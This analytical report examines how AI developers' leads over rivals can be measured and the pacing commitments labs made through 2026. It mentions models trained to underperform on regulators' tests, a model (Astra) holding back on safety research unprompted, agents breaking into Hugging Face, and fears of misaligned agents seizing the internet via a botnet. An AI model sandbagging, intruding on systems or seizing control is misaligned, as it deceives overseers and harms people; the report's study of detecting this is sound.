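Keeping a model private does not protect it from theft, and a thief would prefer it to the released one. Suppose a follower is five months behind the leader's best released model, which is itself two months behind the leader's best internal one. If the follower steals the internal model's weights, it immediately closes a seven-month gap. It would still have fewer chips to run copies on, and it might not know how to build the next version, so the leader could pull ahead again. But by then, any safety argument that assumed no rival had an equally capable system would have failed.

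The leader might not find out that its model had been stolen, because a government that stole it would have good reason to keep it off public leaderboards. Even a modest monthly risk of theft adds up over a long plan. If the risk is 3% a month, a developer that needs six months has a 17% chance of losing its lead to a thief before it finishes.

### Why public scores mislead

Public tests cover only the models that developers release. The difference between these and the models a company uses privately (its internal gap) can hide a change of pace as well as a longer lead. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating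 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that Anthropic had made one unusual jump and that its underlying pace was unchanged.

An example shows how much this can distort a lead. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, or 4.4 months at 14 points a year. If Anthropic also had an internal model six weeks ahead of Fable 5 and was advancing at 28 points a year, the gap would grow by 3.2 points. Moonshot, still gaining 14 points a year, would then need 7.2 months to reach Anthropic's internal model. If Moonshot also had a better private model, the true gap would be smaller, by an amount that can't be calculated from public scores.

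METR had tried a lighter method earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It asked several companies broad questions and had tests run on their models. AI Futures Project considers this a useful start, but the answers came from the companies, and the report gave no numerical estimates of risk.

Developers also choose which test results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot reported, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the ECI, however, Kimi K3 is level with Opus 4.8 and more than three months behind Sol. Moonshot could have gotten its result without cheating, by training hard on the skills that popular tests measure or by leaving out tests on which its model did poorly. AI Futures Project recommends including some private tests in any official index, since nobody can prepare a model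 for questions they have never seen.

Once a regulator uses test scores to decide who must slow down, a company would prefer its models to look weak. It could train them to underperform on those tests, especially tests of AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this. Auditors could give the model some extra training on research tasks, which should quickly restore an ability that was only suppressed. They could also use AI to search the company's records for signs that staff had trained the model to underperform.

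A model might also hold back without being told to, as Astra did on safety research. The company would then misjudge its own model, and an auditor looking for evidence that staff intended this would find none.

### Why compute is a poor substitute

If scores are unreliable, one alternative is to estimate a model's capability from the computing power used to train it, since a government can count chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explained in December 2026 why this works badly. Most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Outside estimates of the compute behind its models have typically been too high.

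Epoch AI's data from 2025 also show that training compute is a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which scored 147.4. OpenAI used perhaps an eighth as much for GPT-5, which was released a month later and scored 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4 and came within 2.4 points of it four months later. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

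A rule that applied only to models above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's models in 2026. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company's total supply of compute limits how many experiments and AI agents it can run, even if the size of one training run is a poor guide to the result. This is why several verification proposals focus on how a company divides its compute across all its activities.

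### Embedded evaluators

An outsider can get much closer to the truth by working inside the company, though the degree of access varies. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using materials that included a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the autumn study, METR's staff interviewed researchers and saw data on each stage of training, forecasts for future models, and the compute that went to different areas.

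Anthropic heavily redacted that study, using its right to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on it. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, much of the evidence also had several plausible readings. The public therefore had to depend on METR's judgment far more than METR considered ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

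That study was separate from Anthropic's program of embedded evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

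OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction when leads are short, because a report published three months late may describe a lead that no longer exists. Fudenberg and Koh also showed that slow disclosure makes it harder for companies to keep pacing together.

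Embedded evaluators are the best available way to judge a single company's pace. They can see internal models, ask staff what the numbers mean and notice when a new model starts doing work that people did a month before. Whether they can compare two companies depends on their contracts. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and may be the only outside body that can see into both. It could in principle confirm to each company that the other was keeping to an agreed pace. But neither company's published terms provide for this, and each company would have to trust METR not to let that company's private information influence what METR told the other.

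Evaluators inside two US companies will learn little about a project in another country. They are also open to pressure. AI Futures Project expects companies to work hard to persuade assessors that their systems are safe, and warns that a government could push assessors to punish a company it disliked. Risk assessments depend on judgment, so bias in them would be hard to prove.

### Audits of how a company divides its compute

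Auditing compute requires less judgment. AI Futures Project proposes that US companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making their models more capable. Auditors with access to company systems would check these shares.

A company could get around the 70% share by serving a friendly customer who used the model to produce training data and then sold the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on records of what their customers do. AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh enough, though it would prefer auditors.

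The 25% share is harder to verify, because safety research and capability research overlap and a regulator knows less about the work than the company does. Publishing the research is meant to solve this problem, because a company that used its safety compute to make models more capable would pay for all of the work and its competitors would get the results for free.

But a company that must publish all its code will not run safety experiments on its most advanced systems, where they would be most useful. AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and would let researchers appeal to the auditors for more exceptions. It would also start the floor at about 5% and raise it only if the research proved useful for safety without speeding up capabilities too much. Chinese developers can also read whatever US companies publish, so a badly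 designed rule could shorten the US lead.

Anthropic devoted 6% of its AI research and development compute to safety in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Among tasks that AI agents directed, the share was 12%. Anthropic has released these figures for one week, which it chose itself, so they are weak evidence about a full year. It also notes that safety research often needs less compute than training large models.

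The 6% is a share of research compute, whereas the proposed 25% is a share of total compute. Suppose half of Anthropic's compute went to research. Safety would then have had 3% of the total and capability research 47%. The proposal would cut the 47% to 5%. AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so capability research would effectively have 10%, about a fifth of its starting level. That is a loss of 2.2 doublings, which would set a company back by 7 to 16 months at 3.25 to 7.2 months per doubling, the values used above to convert safeguards into time. The raw lead is four to eight months, so a company could adopt the full floors and keep its lead only because China would slow down too, and probably only for a limited time.

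A compute audit can show that a company has slowed its research effort, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the company is progressing, since one good algorithm can make up for a large cut in compute. AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors also test internal models, and adjust the floors if capabilities rose too quickly. Anthropic's published index of how much of its AI research Claude does may also help. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the work and contributing to more than 90%. If the share Claude leads rose sharply while compute stayed flat, an auditor would have reason to suspect that progress was speeding up.

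AI Futures Project has also proposed addressing the internal gap directly by letting companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, and released models would again be a fair guide to what was driving research. Auditors would have to examine what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which seems feasible but would take practice. The rule would also give foreign rivals months to distill each model before its developer could use it for AI research.

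### Monitoring the hardware

Within one country, software may be enough to confirm what a company's chips are doing. A secure area of a processor can sign a statement about the program it is running, and a cryptographic proof can show that a calculation took place without revealing the data. AI Futures Project thinks companies could defeat these methods only by physically tampering with machines in their own data centers, which it considers unlikely.

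A government would have more opportunity and skill to tamper, so an agreement between states would need physical devices. One option is a network tap, which records the traffic between machines. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a customer's question usually involves far fewer chips. An inspector might therefore tell the two apart from the pattern of traffic, without reading the contents. Engineers could also modify a data center so that it can run existing models but not train new ones. Neither technology is ready to be used against a determined state, and AI Futures Project wants governments to start funding both now.

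Hardware monitoring can establish whether a known data center is being used to train models. It might work where evaluators couldn't, in a country that would never let a foreign assessor read its companies' email. But it can't show how good the resulting models are, so it is of little use for determining who is ahead.

Counting chips can limit how much compute an unknown rival could have. Suppose inspectors accounted for every chip except a stock equal to one-sixteenth of the leader's. A hidden project would then have at most that much "dark compute", AI Futures Project's term for compute outside an agreement. On the estimate that 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, the project would be about 13 months behind. If copying the leader closed half of that gap, six or seven months would remain. A developer could use that figure in its safety argument, but only if the inventory of chips was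 nearly complete, and no such inventory exists today.

### Whistleblowers

Inspectors have to know where to look, and an employee who reports a violation can tell them. Whistleblowing is therefore the only one of these methods that could expose an unsuspected project. The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 200 employees has an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. Real employees influence one another, and in some countries reporting would be extremely dangerous, so the true chance may be far lower.

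Silence from employees is already poor evidence that nothing is hidden. This method will get weaker as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

| Means of checking | A company's own pace | Its position relative to a known rival | The absence of an unknown rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test scores | Only for released models | Within a few months | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, if one evaluator sees both companies and may compare them | No |
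| Compute audits | Partly, since better algorithms escape them | Very roughly | No |
| Hardware monitoring | Whether a known data center is training | Very roughly | Only a limit on its size, if nearly all chips are accounted for |
| Whistleblowers | Can reveal cheating | Occasionally | No, though they may reveal that one exists |

### Two leads that governments misjudged

The Allied scientists who began work on an atomic bomb reasonably believed they might be years behind Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, uranium mines and, after it invaded Norway, the main supply of heavy water. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work continued only as a modest research program.

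The Allies didn't get firm proof of this until November 1944, when a mission following the advancing troops seized a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, as Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). For more than two years, they had been racing an opponent that was no longer seriously competing. The proof hardly changed what they did. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project that winter because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. While the Allies were watching Germany, another Los Alamos physicist, Klaus Fuchs, was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The Allies lost much of their lead through this theft, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was a close copy of theirs.

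The "missile gap" began after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In 1958, US intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. According to John Prados's *The Soviet Estimate* (1982), analysts had seen few missiles, so they relied on what Soviet factories might be able to produce. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones.

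Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite, and by September 1961 its official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that there were only four, even that estimate was too high.

Satellites could settle whether the Soviet Union led in missiles because its early missiles were huge and needed large launch sites served by railways. Analysts could count the sites they knew about and search along the tracks for others. A big data center is just as hard to hide from a satellite, but a photograph of one doesn't show how good its owner's algorithms are.

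## What companies have promised to do about rivals

A developer that can't measure its lead exactly can still promise in advance what it will do with one. The leading companies have made several such promises since 2018, and competition has put pressure on most of them. These individual cases can show that a company slowed down with rivals close behind, or withdrew a commitment because of them. They can't show how often companies do either, or what a company would have done if it had promised nothing.

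### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

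This promise did not depend on the size of Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic could relax it because of what others did. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

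The promise had some effect while the safeguards were manageable. To keep it, Anthropic built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons and activated them, along with other protections, in May 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first version. GovAI notes that legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on such policies.

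On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what rivals do. One reason was that its tests couldn't establish whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Another reason was that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. RAND has described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

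Competition was the broadest reason. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the same passage that it had not yet had to choose between keeping its promise and staying ahead of a careless rival. The case shows that the mere prospect of that choice can undo a commitment, but not what Anthropic would have done if faced with it.

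Critics could accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, since a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that time approached. The company replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document" and had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined. It could have technically kept the promise by defining those safeguards so weakly that any company could comply, but instead it admitted that it could not meet strict requirements alone.

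That is more honest than quietly weakening the definitions, but anyone relying on the pause has still lost it. The process for changing the policy also gives outsiders little protection. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. A safety argument that relies on such a voluntary policy has to allow for it changing without notice.

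### When a lead still obliges Anthropic to delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The commitments are unchanged in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What the appendix requires |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
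| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar effort or cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close and can't show that its system is safe, or the evidence is unclear | No delay |

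(The last row follows from the others. Anthropic doesn't list it as a separate case.)

Only the commitment in the top row depends on a lead, and it applies only to very advanced models. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress might have doubled, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research, with even faster progress likely to follow.

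Anthropic may be close to that line. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The policy uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, so METR's figure doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the line. But with a range that wide, much is left to the company's judgment.

Even if Anthropic crossed the threshold, the duty to delay would probably not apply. The leading US developer changed so often in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic would find it very hard to get clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or say how many months make a "significant lead".

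Suppose Anthropic had a six-month lead and considered anything under three months insignificant. If it stopped completely and its closest rival kept its pace, the duty would expire after three months, whether or not anyone had made the model safe. The standards of evidence also favor continuing. The duty begins only with clear evidence that no rival is near, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing its lead is significant. A secretive competitor could therefore prevent the duty from arising even if that competitor was a year behind.

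Anthropic itself decides whether these conditions apply. Its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and decides jointly with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers would impose much of the risk anyway. Outside reviewers must examine a risk report on a highly capable model if the public version leaves out important information. They can publish criticism but can't block anything.

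Each company may be right that it adds little to the risk from other developers, but this argument can mislead the companies about their combined risk. If five companies each add a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total is nearly 10%. Anthropic therefore has to publish more when it relies on this argument, including how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to seek regulation.

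Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals is easy to escape because it requires strong evidence about *all* relevant competitors, so a single careless company would release Anthropic from it. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to stress that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic (2026) calls this a clarification, since the company, like any other, already had that freedom. The sentence is notable because Anthropic later postponed a training run when nothing in the appendix obviously required it to.

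### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. It left the details to individual agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can't be fully cautious because the runner-up might cut corners and pass it. If the runner-up would rather help than win, the leader can be fully cautious with any lead at all. The runner-up also contributes its chips and researchers. But the leader still has to stay ahead of the developer in third place, which has promised nothing. OpenAI has promised such help, but it decides for itself whether another project is careful enough and close enough to building AGI to receive it.

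In November 2026 OpenAI was still competing hard with Anthropic. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its charter's promise to stop competing, because neither company led long enough for the other to conclude that its rival would build AGI first. The clause suits a race with one clear leader but offers little guidance in a close one, where race models suggest the danger is greatest.

OpenAI's later clause about rivals, by contrast, could lead it to relax its own safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for models that could cause severe harm, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its own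 safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix have opposite defaults. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival releases something dangerous, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when the company has good evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. If every company became more secretive, OpenAI's requirements would remain, but Anthropic's duty would be less likely to arise. The weakness of OpenAI's clause is that if all developers adopted it, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

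In 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the recommended measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because safeguards do much less good if only some developers use them.

This reasoning is strong for theft. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and one makes its weights impossible to steal, a thief can still target the other four. The reasoning is weaker for a system that might escape its developer's control, because making that system safe removes one possible cause of disaster whatever the other companies do. A developer could reasonably wait for others before paying for extreme security, but it has less excuse to wait before checking its own AI.

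Both companies revise these policies, so the 2025 wording is evidence of what each was willing to promise at the time, but it may not reflect what each would do now.

### The turn to pacing

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were looking for a way to get all of them to slow down together. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. In June the blogger dismissed the pledge as one that "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

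In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary. They made this request because each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they didn't ask any company to do so. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division were among the signatories. They have considerable influence over how fast their companies move, so their signing is good evidence that they considered this influence inadequate without an agreement.

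That month's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made the concern much more concrete. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people at the meeting cited in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). One obstacle the article mentions is the companies' fear that an agreement among themselves would break antitrust law. Another is that Chinese developers might overtake them.

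Amodei published the first pacing essay on September 12. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents, as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. This was the only step Anthropic committed to take whether or not others followed, and it would not itself slow development. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the companies would need an antitrust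 waiver and that coordination with China could rise through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Altman agreed within days and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote only that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the effort. The statements were useful signs of willingness, but none of the three committed his company to a particular speed.

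Governments were much less receptive. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

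The Chinese complaint had some basis, because Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation as well as cooperation. The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead over China. The two goals are compatible in that a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, but China has little reason to welcome a pause that it thinks will preserve an American advantage. The newspaper uses the race model of Roussel and colleagues to argue that China would be more likely to stop if it thought a catastrophe would be worse, and that cutting off its chips does nothing to change its mind.

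### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

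Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an independent outsider would assess them, and a board committee would make sure any problems were fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that these steps might eventually become law.

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the one-page accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development or specify what a company should do if a rival ignores the safeguards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump predicted at the signing that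 there would be a winner, a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord may still help a little. A company that has to pay for audits falls less far behind if its competitors pay too, and the companies could use regular meetings to discuss a common pace if the law ever allowed it. The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

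### The November proposals

That second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. They would submit to tests and audits by the government or government-approved auditors, and would admit embedded evaluators. After training a much more capable model, they would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Safety and security standards would rise with capability, and a public authority could block training or deployment if a company fell short.

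The legal waiting period is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted for itself. If the delays Lifland estimated for the 14-day rule grew in proportion, the legal version would delay the full automation of AI research by roughly two to three months and of nearly all office work by four to six months. Those delays are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, but they would be far too long for a company that adopted the rule alone with only a few weeks' lead.

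Anthropic also voluntarily restricted its most sensitive work to tightly controlled computing clusters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during the training delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

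Tech Trenches questions how much Anthropic gave up. Outsiders never saw the original November date for the next training run and won't see the new one. The company released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. The best evidence that the delay was real is the October prospectus for the share sale, which had already disclosed it as a risk to the business. A false statement in a prospectus could have serious legal consequences, unlike one in an essay.

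### Critics who see protection for incumbents

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would help established companies and hurt new ones, because only rich companies can afford heavy regulation. It also questions METR's independence, reporting that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

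A leader might profit from a common slowdown because its lead would last longer. Suppose it is two months ahead and every company then halves its pace. The gap in capability is the same, but the closest follower now needs four months to close it. The leader can sell the best product for twice as long without improving it.

The leader could also use the same four months to check its systems, so the benefit to the leader doesn't settle whether the policy is wise. Rules for companies at the frontier place little direct burden on a small startup, at least until its models are nearly as capable. The antitrust objection is harder to answer. Companies allowed to agree to slow research might be tempted to discuss prices, customers and product dates too. A pace set by law wouldn't give them that opportunity.

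In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the limits. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) extends the objection to embedded evaluators. Supervisors inside banks can change what banks do because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but METR has no such power. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei's November proposals partly address the lack of penalties, since under them an authority could stop a company from training a model.

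Those powers alarm other critics. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The concern is reasonable, given that the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. A government that can stop an unsafe model could also stop a company it dislikes. Clear published standards and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but not eliminate it.

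### Critics who find pacing too weak

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, though he thought the only safe course was to stop. After the November essay, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level after it began improving itself, six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

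Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the proposals and considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells people who join Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it.

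A company that uses its lead to influence rivals has to keep that lead to go on influencing them, whereas a safety plan that uses the lead for extra checking gives it up by slowing down. Amodei accepts that the leader has more influence and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He adds that a company that isn't in front can still influence others, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes that as a reason not to race for first place. The argument is persuasive for practices that take little time or money, because a rival can copy those from anyone. It is less clear that a company far behind could persuade others to adopt a practice that takes a lot of either.

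Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Häggström's comparison to a driver in fog doesn't address that concern, since the driver has no rivals to worry about. But if the danger is as close as Amodei fears, the comparison is a fair criticism of a 14-day wait.

### What the promises depend on

| Promise | Main condition | Depends on |
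|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Its own models' capabilities, with an emergency exception | Neither a lead nor, in ordinary circumstances, rivals' conduct |
| Anthropic, 2026: delay until risk is contained | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Its own lead |
| Anthropic, 2026: delay to match rivals' precautions | All relevant competitors have strong ones | Rivals' conduct |
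| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing and assist | A careful project is about to reach AGI first | A rival's lead and conduct |
| OpenAI, 2025: keep requirements unless risks change | No rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rivals' conduct |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: adopt recommended safeguards | Others may have to adopt similar ones | Rivals' conduct |
| Altman, September 2026: slow down | Rival labs slow down too | Rivals' conduct |
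| Anthropic, September 2026: admit evaluators | None | Neither |
| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days | None, but Anthropic calls it an experiment | Neither |
| White House accord, September 2026: controls and audits | None, and no enforcement | Neither |

Most promises that don't depend on a company's lead or its rivals' conduct require little delay. The main exception was Anthropic's original commitment to pause, which the company withdrew before it could require a long delay. This pattern is roughly what Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts for companies that would slow down if others did, but not alone. It only weakly supports the model, because companies write their policies for employees, customers and legislators as well as for rivals.

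Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals, and Altman has offered to slow down alongside them. These conditional promises might be enough to start a joint slowdown if each company could see that the others were ready. They are just as consistent with no company slowing down, because each can keep waiting for better evidence about the others.

Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos model is the closest any of these companies has come to giving up a lead for safety. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports. Both the size of the lead and the amount given up are Anthropic's own estimates. During the delay, Anthropic's staff could use a version of the model, and competitors couldn't distill it. Delaying a release can therefore use up much less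 of a lead than halting research for the same length of time.

The training delay should be a better test in January 2027. Amodei has promised to extend it if the safety and security work isn't good enough by then. If Anthropic starts training on schedule with OpenAI and Google close behind, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it finished the work or gave in to competitive pressure, unless METR's staff inside the company publish what they saw.
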